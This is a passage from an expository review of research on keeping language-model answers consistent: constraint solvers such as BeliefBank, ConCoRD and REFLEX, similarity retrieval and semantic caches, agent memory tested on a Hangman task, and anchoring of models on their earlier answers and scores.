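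The gains in accuracy need careful interpretation because the researchers built the answer key with the same constraints the solver uses. They labelled by hand only the sentences that no other sentence in the network implied, and derived the other labels from the constraints. They call these labels "silver" rather than gold because the implications have exceptions. A record that obeys the constraints will tend to agree with a key built from them, so some of the rise in F1 probably reflects the same rise in consistency. The method also suited Macaw because the model tended to accept false statements, and constraints such as "if X is a dog, X is not a bird" are good at correcting that error. A model that tended to reject true statements might gain less.

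A brief trial tested the effect of outside corrections. After the first batch, a person corrected all the wrong answers in the record, six on average, and the system continued with the solver alone. By the end, F1 and consistency had each risen two points beyond the direct gain from the corrected answers. This is preliminary evidence that a correction can spread to related answers, as the correction test requires.

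### How BeliefBank went wrong

Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver changed the answer to "a rat is a cat". The recorded answers also included that rats catch mice and have tails, and each counted as weak evidence that a rat is a cat. The combined penalties for contradicting this evidence outweighed the penalty for violating even a strong constraint against classing a rat as a feline. Kassner and colleagues conclude that the solver is sensitive to the number and weights of the constraints, even after automatic tuning.

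Adding penalties together makes sense when each constraint contributes independent evidence. A cat's traits are hardly independent, since many other animals have several of them. But the sum still grows with each added trait, so the solver can wrongly assign animals to a category that has many listed traits.

Feedback made results depend on the order of the questions. Macaw normally accepted that a poodle is a dog, but denied it when an earlier mistake, "a poodle is not a mammal", appeared in the context. This is anchoring, the pull of an earlier answer on a new one. The solver alone avoids this problem because after each batch it starts again from all of the model's raw answers, each given without seeing the others. The same questions in another order should therefore produce the same record. Adding feedback to the solver gave BeliefBank its best scores, raising F1 by 0.8 points and consistency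 by one point, but removed this protection.

### Constraints from a second model

Writing constraints by hand is slow, and BeliefBank's 2,612 cover only some simple properties of animals and plants. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) introduces ConCoRD, a system that replaces handwritten constraints with the predictions of a second model. This *inference model* reads two sentences and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

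ConCoRD works on a batch of questions at once. The main model proposes one or more answers to each question, with probabilities. The system turns each question-answer pair into a statement, and the inference model compares the statements in pairs. A MaxSAT solver then chooses one answer per question. In one example, the main model gives Tbilisi as the most probable capital of both Georgia and Afghanistan. The inference model detects a conflict, and the solver switches the answer for Afghanistan to Kabul, the main model's next most probable answer.

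If the inference model gives a relation probability $p$, violating that relation multiplies the score of a set of answers by $1 - p$, which is a penalty of $-\ln(1-p)$ on the log score. The penalty is 2.3 for a relation with probability 0.9 and 4.6 for one with probability 0.99. The researchers also tuned the balance between the two models and the minimum confidence for keeping a relation.

On the BeliefBank questions, ConCoRD raised Macaw's F1 from 83.1 to 91.4 and its consistency from 83.5 to 92.0. These final scores are not comparable with those in the BeliefBank paper, where Macaw started at a much lower F1 of 69.3 even though both papers used the same size of model. When Mitchell and colleagues ran the hand-written constraints in their own setup, F1 reached 86.2 and consistency 93.4. The estimated constraints thus produced more accurate answers that agreed slightly less with the official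 rules. The researchers suggest that filtering out doubtful relations worked better than strictly following a fixed list.

The gains were smaller on related questions about photographs, where accuracy rose by five points for one model and two for another. The best inference model also varied by task, for reasons the researchers could not identify.

Mitchell and colleagues also found a problem similar to the rat problem. An answer that implies many other statements can be rejected because the main model marks a few of them false, even when most of them hold. They adjusted the penalties to reward an answer for each implied statement recorded as true, which consistently improved results.

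ConCoRD can also use outside evidence, adding a sentence from a document as a statement that the solver must treat as true. When asked for Australia's first capital, one model preferred Canberra, but the system chose Melbourne after adding a sentence explaining that Melbourne was the initial capital after Federation in 1901. Across 2,713 questions, the improvement was modest. For the largest model, the overlap between its answers and the correct ones rose from 33.2% to 35.1%, while always picking the best of its four candidates would have given 42.3%.

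### Constraints from the model itself

A third source of constraints is the model being checked. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) describes REFLEX, a system that asks a model why each possible answer might be true and then uses those reasons as constraints on the model's answers.

One question was which animal gives live birth, a giraffe or a spider. The model accepted both statements when asked about each separately, and was more confident about spiders. REFLEX then proceeds as follows:

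1. It turns each option into a statement and asks the model for premises that would imply it. For giraffes, the premises are that mammals give live birth and that a giraffe is a mammal.
2. It asks the model whether it accepts each premise, and whether the premises really imply the statement. The answers become beliefs and constraints, with the model's confidence as their weights.
3. It repeats this for the premises themselves, down to a fixed depth.
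4. It adds the negation of every statement, with a constraint that exactly one of each pair should be true, and a constraint that one option should be chosen.
5. A MaxSAT solver finds the cheapest set of labels.

In this case the solver rejected the claim about spiders and kept the one about giraffes. A typical question produced over 350 statements and rules.

The negations in step 4 are useful because models sometimes accept both a sentence and its opposite. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) reports that LLaMA-2 70B, an open model from 2023, answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is *not* an organism. The negation constraints also mattered most for REFLEX. On one set of questions, consistency fell from 96.1% to 90.4% without them, but only to 93.8% without the implications that the model had supplied as reasons.

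Across three sets of multiple-choice questions, REFLEX raised consistency by 8 to 11 points, to about 96%. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 79.4% to 79.9% on one set, 74.0% to 75.0% on another, and 80.2% to 80.0% on the third. The benefit was that each answer now came with a chain of premises that the system accepted and that implied the answer. This is closer to consistency based on reasons than BeliefBank's record, although the reasons may be bad.

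Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong. In about 30% of them, the model had failed to supply an important rule. For example, when asked which organ a person cannot survive losing, the system chose a lung over the liver because no rule mentioned that people have two lungs. In about another 30%, the solver could not correct a false belief, either because the model had assigned it high confidence or because the evidence against it was weak. About 10% involved bad rules, such as the inference that, because some people don't mind not moving for an hour and breathing is a kind of movement, some people don't mind not breathing for an hour.

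REFLEX builds a new belief graph for each question and then discards it, so it keeps no record of its answers from one question to the next. The researchers list a persistent record as future work. They tested REFLEX only on an 11-billion-parameter model and left open whether it would help larger and newer models.

### Tests on recent models

Work from 2026 tests related methods on much stronger models. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* takes its constraints from a document. The model reads a "case file", such as the rules for scheduling meetings in rooms of limited capacity, and answers roughly five related questions. For each question, the model must decide whether the file implies a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open.

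After each answer, the model translates its commitment into logic, and a solver checks whether the file and all the answers so far can be true together. If they can't, the solver identifies a small group of conflicting answers, and the model proposes a repair. In one example, a model says that two meetings may overlap and later says that overlapping meetings never exceed the room's capacity, although these two would. The system changes the first answer to "unknown".

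With the solver, the share of question sets without a contradiction rose from 56% to 94% for DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from 2025. Accuracy on single questions rose from 80% to 85%, but asking the model to reason step by step gave 84% without the solver. The most accurate method, at 86%, was a majority vote over 20 attempts at each question, but it doesn't compare answers to different questions, and it left contradictions in 37% of the question sets.

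The study's figures for gpt-oss-120b and three other models are similar. The direction of the changes is more certain than their size, because DeepSeek-R1's starting accuracy is 80% in one of the study's tables and 68% in another. The solver also guarantees much of the gain in consistency, because the system keeps repairing answers until they pass the same kind of check used to score them.

When several repairs are possible, this system chooses the one that withdraws the fewest earlier answers. This favours whatever the model said first, which could cause problems under the order test, but it seems to have done little harm here. Forbidding any change to earlier answers lowered average accuracy by only one point and the share of consistent sets by two points. A likely reason is that the case file settles most conflicts, so the order of the answers matters less than it would in a record with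 no outside authority.

All the systems so far need someone to state the constraints or a model to estimate them one at a time. In *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026) instead ask a language model whether a whole group of claims can be true together, because checking pairs, as ConCoRD does, misses some contradictions. For example, any two of the claims "Ada works in Paris or Rome and nowhere else", "Ada does not work in Paris" and "Ada does not work in Rome" can be true together, but all three cannot.

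Their method, QXR, first submits the full set of claims to the model. If the model finds a conflict, QXR splits the set and tests the parts, including claims from one part while it searches the other, because a conflict may involve claims from both. It narrows the search to a minimal conflicting group, deletes a claim from it, and repeats until the model finds no more conflicts. They compared this with asking the model to fix the whole set at once. On about 28 claims drawn from edited Wikipedia pages, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 57% of the claims it should have kept when it fixed the whole set at once, and 97% with QXR. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 62% to 96%.

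The advantage did not hold everywhere. Opus 4.6 did slightly better in a single pass on another set of claims, where the conflicts were often simpler, as did Sonnet 4.5 on a set of conflicting search results. Strong models can apparently repair some sets of claims without a special procedure, though not reliably.

The experiments also used claims from documents rather than a system's earlier answers. When two claims contradict each other, deleting either one restores consistency, and the researchers accepted every equally small repair as correct, so a repair could keep the false claim and still get full marks. He and colleagues warn that automatic deletion may suppress valid minority evidence. They suggest giving reliable claims more weight, as MaxSAT does, but did not test this.

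Few recent studies describe systems that keep a record of answers across conversations and also revise it. Cochinescu (2026), in *Truth for Believable AI*, describes a system that stores each fact with a confidence score and its source. When a new answer contradicts a stored one, the system keeps the one with higher confidence; it has no constraint solver. A user can overturn a stored answer if the system's confidence in it is below 0.75 or if a document supports the correction. The system logs every change and admits a mistake only if the log contains a matching entry.

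In tests, the system accepted 44% of true corrections to stored answers and 15% of false ones, so it distinguished them to some extent but still refused most of the true ones. The results are weak evidence about current assistants because the model had only half a billion weights, the test covered 60 facts, and several of the checks Cochinescu set in advance failed.

One of its results still matters for any system that weighs answers by confidence. Cochinescu compared two ways of measuring confidence. When the system used the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, its more confident answers were *less* likely to be right, with a score of 0.41 where chance is 0.5. When it asked the same question several times and counted how often the answers agreed, the score was 0.66. BeliefBank's weights came from the model's stated confidence in its answer. If that kind of confidence is misleading,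 a solver will find the repair with the lowest total penalty and still keep the wrong answer.

### Why the source of the constraints matters

In these experiments, accuracy rose most when the constraints came from outside the model whose answers were being repaired. BeliefBank's solver used hand-checked constraints and added 16.5 points to Macaw's F1. ConCoRD took its constraints from a second model and added 8.3 points. REFLEX took them from the model itself, which improved consistency but added almost nothing to accuracy. The studies used different models, questions and answer keys, so the comparison is only suggestive.

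However, there is good reason to expect the pattern, because when the same weights produce both an answer and the rule for checking it, one misconception can shape both. Daniels's independence constraint rules out this kind of circular support. The model in REFLEX assigned high confidence to two false statements, that river deltas are water reservoirs and that water reservoirs can always provide freshwater. It had correctly rejected the statement that deltas always provide freshwater, but the solver changed that answer to match the two false statements.

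A second model reduces this risk only as far as its mistakes differ from the first model's. People make mistakes too, but a person can inspect a written constraint and correct it. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) removed the need for a solver by training a model on BeliefBank's constraints, but someone still has to write the constraints.

Constraints are easier to defend when they come from a case file or a company's refund policy, because such a document has authority over the answers. If the policy allows refunds within 30 days, an assistant that refuses one on day 20 is wrong regardless of what it answered before. Moral advice has no such document, so the solver would enforce the developer's own view of which differences between cases matter.

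A more practical problem in open conversation is identifying when a new answer and a recorded one describe the same thing in different words. Kassner and colleagues quote a real exchange in which a model answered that oxygen is colourless, then that it is blue, then that plants produce oxygen, and then that the gas plants produce is green. A solver could remove these contradictions if it had a constraint that a colourless thing is neither blue nor green. To apply the constraint to the last answer, though, the system would also have to identify "the gas plants produce" as oxygen.

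## Finding the earlier answer that bears on a new question

The second premise in the argument for memory was that a system can find the earlier answer that bears on a new question. A system with a few dozen stored answers can place them all in the context, but one with thousands has to choose which to include. BeliefBank used its hand-checked constraints to pick the most relevant beliefs. Open conversation has no such constraints, so most systems retrieve the stored answers most similar to the new question.

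### Retrieval by similarity

An *embedding model* is a neural network that turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Developers typically train it so that similar texts get vectors close together and dissimilar texts get vectors far apart, as *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) explains. A memory system computes a vector for each answer it stores. When a new question comes in, the system computes a vector for that too, scores it against the stored vectors and returns the few texts with the highest scores. The usual score for two vectors $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them,

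$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge.

This would probably work for the padlock example in the first section, because a question about whether the browser's padlock means a shop is honest is close in topic to a stored answer about HTTPS. But the score measures how similar two texts are, and very similar texts can still contradict each other.

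*MATCHA* (Li, Etoglu and colleagues, 2026) measured how little a contradiction lowers the similarity score between two sentences. Compared with the reference sentence "Growth is not affected by caffeine consumption," a common embedding method scored "Drinking coffee does not affect your growth" at 0.81 and "Drinking coffee will stunt your growth" at 0.77. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, correct statements averaged 0.71 and incorrect ones 0.63. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that rewrite their own memory, cites the result as evidence that similarity scores can fail to reflect contradictions.

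An earlier answer that conflicts with the new one scores nearly as high as one that agrees with it, so a system searching for contradictions is likely to retrieve it. But if the system takes a high score as a sign of agreement and skips the comparison step, it can miss the conflict.

Researchers can retrain the measure to tell agreement from contradiction. Li and colleagues trained theirs on triples of a reference, a statement that agrees with it and one that doesn't, and the TruthfulQA averages moved apart to 0.63 and 0.16. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) uses a similar method to make an embedding model respond to factual agreement instead of topic. These measures should be better at judging whether two answers agree, but worse at searching for a conflict, because they rate conflicting answers as dissimilar. A system could search with an ordinary embedding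 model and judge the results with a retrained one.

Other contradictory answers have little similarity to each other. Suppose a shop's assistant has told one customer "We deliver only within Germany" and now tells another "Your parcel will reach Lisbon on Friday." These answers conflict because Lisbon is not in Germany, a fact neither of them states. If the record also holds hundreds of compatible answers about parcels arriving on Fridays, those will probably score as more similar to the new answer, and a system that retrieves the top ten will miss the conflicting one.

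### Conflicts that no pair reveals

Comparing answers two at a time misses some conflicts, as with the three claims about where Ada works. It would also miss the conflict among "Anna is taller than Ben", "Ben is taller than Carla" and "Carla is taller than Anna", because any two of these can be true together.

Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical. A record of 10,000 answers contains

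$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 9{,}999}{2} = 49{,}995{,}000$$

pairs and about 167 billion trios. Checking answers as they arrive spreads out the work, but a new answer still has to be compared with 10,000 stored answers to rule out conflicts in pairs, and with some 50 million pairs of stored answers to rule out conflicts in trios. Errors add up too. If a checker wrongly reports a conflict in one pair out of a thousand, a full check of the pairs produces about 50,000 false alarms.

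Retrieval cuts the record to a handful of answers that a solver or a model can check as a group, as QXR does with sets of claims. But the group has to include every answer involved in the conflict. Suppose the record holds "Anna is taller than Ben", "Ben is taller than Carla" and "Carla is taller than Dana", and a user asks whether Dana is taller than Anna. The answer about Ben and Carla mentions neither Dana nor Anna, so the system may not retrieve it, and without it a "yes" is consistent with the other two answers. The system could search again for Ben and Carla, whose names appear in the first results. Each further search makes a complete group more likely but also brings in more irrelevant answers.

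### Caches that accept similar questions

The simple cache described earlier returns a stored reply only when a question is repeated word for word. A *semantic cache* also returns one when the new question's similarity score against a stored question exceeds a chosen threshold. This could give the system paraphrase consistency, but it can also produce two kinds of error, which *MemBoost* (2026) calls *false hits* and *false misses*. A false hit gives the user the reply to a different question, and a false miss sends a question to the model even though a suitable reply was in the store.

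Raising the threshold reduces false hits and adds false misses. No setting removes both if the wrong question scores higher than the right one. Suppose the cache holds a reply to "What is the tallest mountain in the Alps?" It should reuse the reply for "Which Alpine peak is highest?" but not for "What is the tallest mountain in the Swiss Alps?" Write $k$ for the stored question, $q^+$ for the one that should get its reply and $q^-$ for the one that should not. If

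$$\cos(k, q^-) \ge \cos(k, q^+),$$

then every threshold low enough to accept $q^+$ also accepts $q^-$. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) gives this argument and notes that such cases are common, because an added condition like "Swiss" changes the required answer but hardly moves the vector. Like the simple cache, a semantic cache also repeats any wrong reply it has stored, such as "the Matterhorn" for the tallest mountain in the Alps.

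*TweakLLM* (2025) measured the trade-off between wrong hits and missed ones on pairs of similar questions from the website Quora. At a threshold of 0.70, about 10% of cache hits returned a reply that didn't answer the user's question. When a second model re-scored the candidates and the threshold was 0.97, 3% of hits were wrong, but the cache caught only about a fifth of the questions it could have answered. *TweakLLM* proposes having a small model adapt the stored reply to the new question instead of returning it word for word.

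A threshold that works for one kind of query can also fail for another. Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, tested caches on five streams of queries, including chat prompts and web searches. Each cache had an error budget, such as wrong stored replies to at most 1% of all queries. A fixed threshold of 0.97 answered 66% of the chat prompts and 23% of the web searches from the store, but in the worst case its error rate was ten times the budget. A threshold tuned on the first tenth of a stream did no better when the topics then changed, and its error rate reached more than eleven times a budget of 1%.

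An earlier system, vCache, learns a separate rule for each stored reply instead of using a common threshold. It sends some similar questions to the model anyway and checks whether the stored reply would have been suitable. It kept within budget in 14 of 15 tests, but it needs at least four such checks before it can reuse a reply. With a budget of 1%, it answered only 3.5% of the web searches from the store. Cui and colleagues' own cache, Surplus, speeds this up by letting paraphrases of a question share their checks. It kept within budget in all 15 tests and answered 6.9% of the searches. Many of the other searches presumably had no suitable reply in the store, but some did, since thresholds chosen with hindsight would have allowed at least four times as many hits as vCache got.

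In these tests, the caches check whether a stored reply is right by comparing it with the model's fresh answer to the new question, so a mistake that the model makes both times would presumably count as correct. A cache that meets its budget therefore rarely repeats a reply the model would no longer give, but its replies may still be false.

### Shared documents

Many companies connect a model to a collection of documents, such as their help pages. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, the system retrieves passages that resemble the question and adds them to the model's context. The collection could make answers consistent even though it is not an answer record, because two users who word a question differently might get answers from the same page.

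Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, tested factual consistency on 21,830 simple facts, each phrased in several ways. An inconsistent model might place the painter Anne Redpath's death in Edinburgh under one wording and in London under another. They compared LLaMA, a family of ordinary language models, with Atlas, which retrieved 20 passages for each query. The smaller Atlas model, with 330 million weights, gave the same answer to 74% of pairs of paraphrases, compared with 71% for the largest LLaMA, which has 65 billion weights. Without the passages, Atlas fell to 60%, although that comparison is a little unfair because it was trained to use them.

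The researchers then examined why the passages helped. On average, two wordings of the same question retrieved about half the same passages. When every wording was given the passages retrieved for one of them, consistency rose from 74% to 79%. When every wording was given the same passages about a different subject, consistency fell to 61%, about the level without any passages. Sharing the same text was therefore not enough, and the text had to contain evidence about the question, as the working definition of principled consistency requires. Even with identical, relevant passages, about a fifth of the pairs still disagreed.

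*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) reports the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model than Atlas and LLaMA. Researchers at the bank Capital One and the University of Maryland were concerned with cases such as an assistant giving two customers different steps for closing a savings account because one wrote "close" and the other "shut down". They had a model paraphrase questions from six public sets, retrieved five documents for each wording, and had Llama 3.1 8B answer with randomness turned off. A second model judged whether the answers conveyed the same information. They then repeated the test with the same five documents for every wording.

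| Question set | Overlap of retrieved documents (%) | Agreement, own documents for each wording (%) | Agreement, same documents for all (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 32.5 | 77.8 | 88.5 |
| HotpotQA | 46.0 | 62.5 | 71.9 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 52.4 | 65.5 | 76.4 |
| MuSiQue | 36.6 | 48.2 | 69.7 |
| ELI5 | 27.1 | 62.8 | 74.2 |
| Natural Questions | 38.9 | 53.2 | 68.2 |

The overlap is the number of documents that both wordings retrieve, divided by the number that either retrieves. An overlap of a third means that two sets of five share about two and a half documents. Rewording a question therefore often replaces half the evidence. Holding the documents constant raised agreement by 9 to 22 points. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the paraphrases, since a model wrote them and may have changed the meaning in places.

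Overlap alone doesn't predict agreement well. TriviaQA has one of the lowest overlaps in the table but the highest agreement, probably because many documents contain the same well-known facts or because the model can answer without retrieval. Hagström and colleagues also found only a weak correlation (0.16) between how many passages two wordings of a question shared and whether their answers matched. Finding the same document matters most when only one document has the answer, as is usually the case with a company's refund policy.

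### Notes kept by agents

Agent memory systems write their own notes as a conversation proceeds and retrieve them later. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) describes four such systems. Mem0 has a language model extract facts from recent messages and then add, update or delete entries in its store. A-Mem writes short notes with keywords and links related ones together. LightMem compresses the messages, divides them by topic and stores summaries. MemoryOS moves material through short-, medium- and long-term stores, using a score to decide what to keep longest. In the paper's setup, each system retrieved seven to ten notes at every turn.

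These systems can fail before any search begins, because they have to select what to record before the later question arrives. Suppose an assistant accepts a late return because the jacket arrived damaged, and the memory system records only "User returned a jacket." When another customer asks about a damaged lamp, no search will find the reason for the earlier decision, because the note omits it. A note can also be out of date by the time the system retrieves it.

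### The word that nobody wrote down

Baldelli and colleagues studied the extreme case, in which a model must stay consistent with something it has never said. In Hangman, the host thinks of a word, shows a blank for each letter, and fills in the letters that the player guesses correctly. A language model hosting the game may choose a word in its hidden reasoning, the working text that some models produce before they reply. Standard chat software discards this reasoning after each turn, so the transcript that the model reads on the next turn shows the blanks and the guesses but not the word.

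The researchers give a proof that a model reading only the public transcript cannot guarantee both secrecy and consistency. Suppose the transcript shows "_ a _ e" and the player guesses K. If the word is "cake", the host must fill in a K. If it is "game", the host must say that there is none. Write $H$ for the transcript, $x$ for the new guess and $y$ for the reply. The model chooses its reply with probabilities

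$$P(y \mid H, x),$$

and neither $H$ nor $x$ depends on which word the host had in mind. The probabilities are therefore the same in both cases, but the rules require opposite replies, so the model cannot be certain of being right in both. Choosing at random doesn't help. Writing the word into the transcript would solve the problem, but it would also end the game.

The proof assumes that the secret could be either word, given everything the model can read. It therefore rules out consistency only for a host that makes a free choice, keeps it secret and stores it nowhere. A model that always chose "cake", or that worked out its word again each turn by applying a fixed rule to the opening message, could stay consistent without any memory, because its weights would produce the same word every time.

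To find out what models do in practice, the researchers let each one host for four turns and then copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the word was a particular candidate. The five candidates included the revealed word, and all of them fitted the blanks and guesses so far. A model passed if it said yes to the revealed word and no to the other four, and had not given the word away earlier. In a second task, the model played a patient with a secret illness, as it might for a medical student practising diagnosis, and the player asked about symptoms.

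The researchers tested two sizes each of the open models gpt-oss and Qwen3, running each combination of task, method and model 50 times. The table gives the lowest and highest pass rates among the four models.

| Method | Hangman (%) | Diagnosis (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 2–12 | 2–26 |
| Mem0 | 2–8 | 2–50 |
| A-Mem | 2–6 | 4–32 |
| LightMem | 0–8 | 0–38 |
| MemoryOS | 0–14 | 0–8 |
| All hidden reasoning kept | 82–98 | 16–82 |
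| Private note, model decides when to update it | 12–78 | 14–50 |
| Private note, updated by a fixed procedure | 76–100 | 18–96 |

The four memory systems did about as badly at Hangman as no memory at all. They build their notes from the public conversation, which never contained the secret word, so better retrieval could not have helped them. Without a stored word, each branch in effect guesses separately whether to confirm a candidate. Some models denied every candidate, including the word they had just revealed in another branch, and others confirmed several. Baldelli and colleagues also documented failures at Hangman in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude (then running GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5).

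The remedy that worked best was a private note, usually under 100 tokens, in which the model recorded its plans, facts and conclusions. The software put the note back into the context at every turn, so the model never had to search for it. Keeping all the hidden reasoning also worked well at Hangman, but it took up about ten times as much context. The note was less reliable when the model had to decide when to update it, particularly for Qwen3 32B, whose Hangman score fell from 92% to 12%.

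The diagnosis results are less clear-cut. Baldelli and colleagues write that the memory systems performed no better than the models alone, but with the larger gpt-oss model, Mem0 passed 50% of the time and the model alone 26%. Qwen3 32B passed at most 20% of its diagnosis runs with any method because it tended to reveal the illness, which keeping the secret in a private note does not prevent.

A store of past answers has the same gap when it records a decision without the reason for it. Suppose an assistant grants a refund because the customer was recently bereaved, but replies only "Your refund is approved." If the assistant retrieves this reply in a later context, it can copy the outcome but can't determine which new cases are like the old one. The assistant could write down its reason along with its answer, as the Hangman host writes down its word. But the host's note determines the secret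 from then on, because nothing else does, whereas the assistant's stated reason may not be what produced its answer.

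## How earlier answers and past decisions sway a new one

The third premise in the argument for memory was that a model will weigh an earlier answer properly once the answer is in its context. The anchoring in BeliefBank, where one early mistake about poodles led to another, gave reason to doubt this. Later experiments have measured how much earlier answers influence new ones, both when the same question is repeated and when a similar case comes up.

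### When a model can read its first answer

Bayes' rule gives a standard for weighing an earlier answer against new advice. Suppose a model chooses between two options and has confidence $p$ in its choice. An independent adviser who is right with probability $a$ then picks the other option. The model's confidence in its first choice should now be

$$\frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a) + (1-p)\,a}.$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $a = 0.7$, confidence should fall from 0.80 to 0.63, and the model should keep its answer. Reading its first answer should change nothing, because that answer came from the same weights and question and so adds no evidence.

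Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, compared models with this standard. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, 2,000 questions such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3, and recorded the probability it gave to each option. A second prompt then asked for a final answer. This prompt either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". It also included advice from a fictitious second language model, along with a statement of how often that adviser was right, from 50% to 100% of the time. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blanked out. Because the adviser was fictitious, the researchers could set both its answers and its accuracy.

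The table shows how often the final answer differed from the first.

| Test | First answer hidden (%) | First answer shown (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds of advice together | 32.5 | 13.1 |
| Disagreeing advice only | 85.0 | 39.2 |
| Invented cities, with every latitude listed in the context | 33.2 | 17.2 |
| First answer attributed to another model | 31.3 | 33.2 |

When the prompt showed the first answer and blanked out the advice, Gemma never changed its answer. Its confidence was also about 0.21 too high, although it had received no new information. When the first answer was hidden and there was still no advice, its confidence was almost exactly right.

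Simple copying doesn't explain this bias. In another test, the model only had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. It then changed the answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they left its real answer in place, so its answer still depended on the question. It still kept a plainly wrong answer about a quarter of the time, though some of those prompts also contained advice. The test with invented cities rules out another explanation, that models rely more on text in the context than on knowledge in their weights, because all the information in that test was in the context and the bias remained.

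The model's bias toward its first answer disappeared when the prompt attributed that answer to another model. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from a drive for self-consistency, which resembles people's tendency to favour options they have already chosen.

Gemma also gave too much weight to disagreement. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule allows, while supporting advice moved it only 1.1 times as far. In the example above, a shift 2.58 times the correct size would take confidence from 0.80 to about 0.37, and the model would switch answers when it should have kept its first one. On a question with two options, advice from an adviser described as 50% accurate provides no information, yet it made Gemma switch more than half the time whenever its confidence was below 0.77.

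A memory system could therefore make a model change its answers too rarely or too often, depending on how the system presents the old answer and whether the new context includes a challenge to it. GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to answers they could see. All these models are from 2024 and 2025, and the questions had short answers with no reasoning attached.

### Earlier scores and failed attempts

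The result on attribution suggests presenting stored answers as someone else's. This would be easy to do, but research on models that act as judges gives reason to doubt that it would be enough. Companies use such models to score texts, and a score from one round of revision can remain in the context for the next. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models rate 20 texts from 0 to 5. One version of the prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring guide. Another added an attempt number, a note that the text was a revision, and a randomly chosen "prior score" below 4. The prompt did not attribute this score to the model.

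Seven of the eight models rated the same texts lower on average when the prompt included the prior score. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. If a rating of 4 counts as a pass, Claude's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points.

The size of the prior score did not always matter. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 responded almost identically whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9, although on a summary its ratings partly followed the prior score. The models may have reacted to the suggestion that the text had already failed once. The experiment cannot separate this effect from that of the score, because the attempt number and the score always appeared together.

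The researchers also tested anchoring on 441 marketing messages that people had sorted into three categories, including compliant and prohibited. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it saw only the message, but 11.3% when it also saw the wrong label. For the other messages, the researchers supplied a wrong label themselves, and GPT-4.1 switched to that label on 17 of the 167 it had judged correctly. The drop in corrections on the first test counts against the model, because it had the same evidence in both conditions.

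Telling the model to disregard the earlier judgment helped in one case but not in another. With the messages, the warning reduced the estimated loss of accuracy from 7.8 points to zero. When GPT-4.1 scored a summary, the drop was 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it, and asking for a step-by-step analysis increased it to 0.63. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore recommend leaving irrelevant earlier scores out of the context.

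Even an answer marked as wrong can mislead a model. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models difficult problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, along with one or two incorrect worked solutions, and told them to check each solution before writing their own. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 points. On a small set of competition problems, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy dropped from 52% to 18% after it read one wrong solution. Accuracy still fell substantially on nearly every set of problems when the researchers also told the models that the solution was wrong and warned them not to copy it.

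In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24, so a program can compare the structure of different attempts. After reading a failed attempt, models produced new ones that were closer to it in structure than attempts they made without seeing it. Some models recovered fully if they had recognised the error themselves, but gpt-oss-20b did not. Its accuracy declined when it repeatedly revised its own solutions, but a majority vote over its independent attempts improved accuracy.

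The strongest models were affected much less. On the same competition problems, GPT-5 fell from 88.8% to 88.1% and Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 98.8%, although GPT-5 lost six points on another set. For smaller models, at least, leaving a refuted answer out of the context may be better than keeping it there with a note that it is wrong.

### Earlier answers to other questions

The irrelevance test checks whether answers to other questions also cause anchoring, which would make it harder to contain. Companies often save money by having a model judge many items in one conversation, and *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested this practice. Twelve models judged whether code was ready for use, comments were acceptable or meals were healthy. They saw each item either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts that were mostly "yes" or mostly "no".

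The earlier verdicts shifted the next one by about five percentage points on average. Five earlier verdicts had as much effect as fifty, and the shift was about twice as large on items the model was already unsure about. The direction of the shift is less clear. Temkit describes a pull towards the majority verdict, but by the paper's own definition of its score, the negative average it reports would mean a push away from the majority. A shift in either direction fails the irrelevance test. The estimate also depends on how one treats the 7% of replies that the software could not read as yes or no, and under the least favourable assumption the effect almost vanishes. Temkit suggests using a fresh context for every item, but this would preserve the isolation that memory systems are meant to end.

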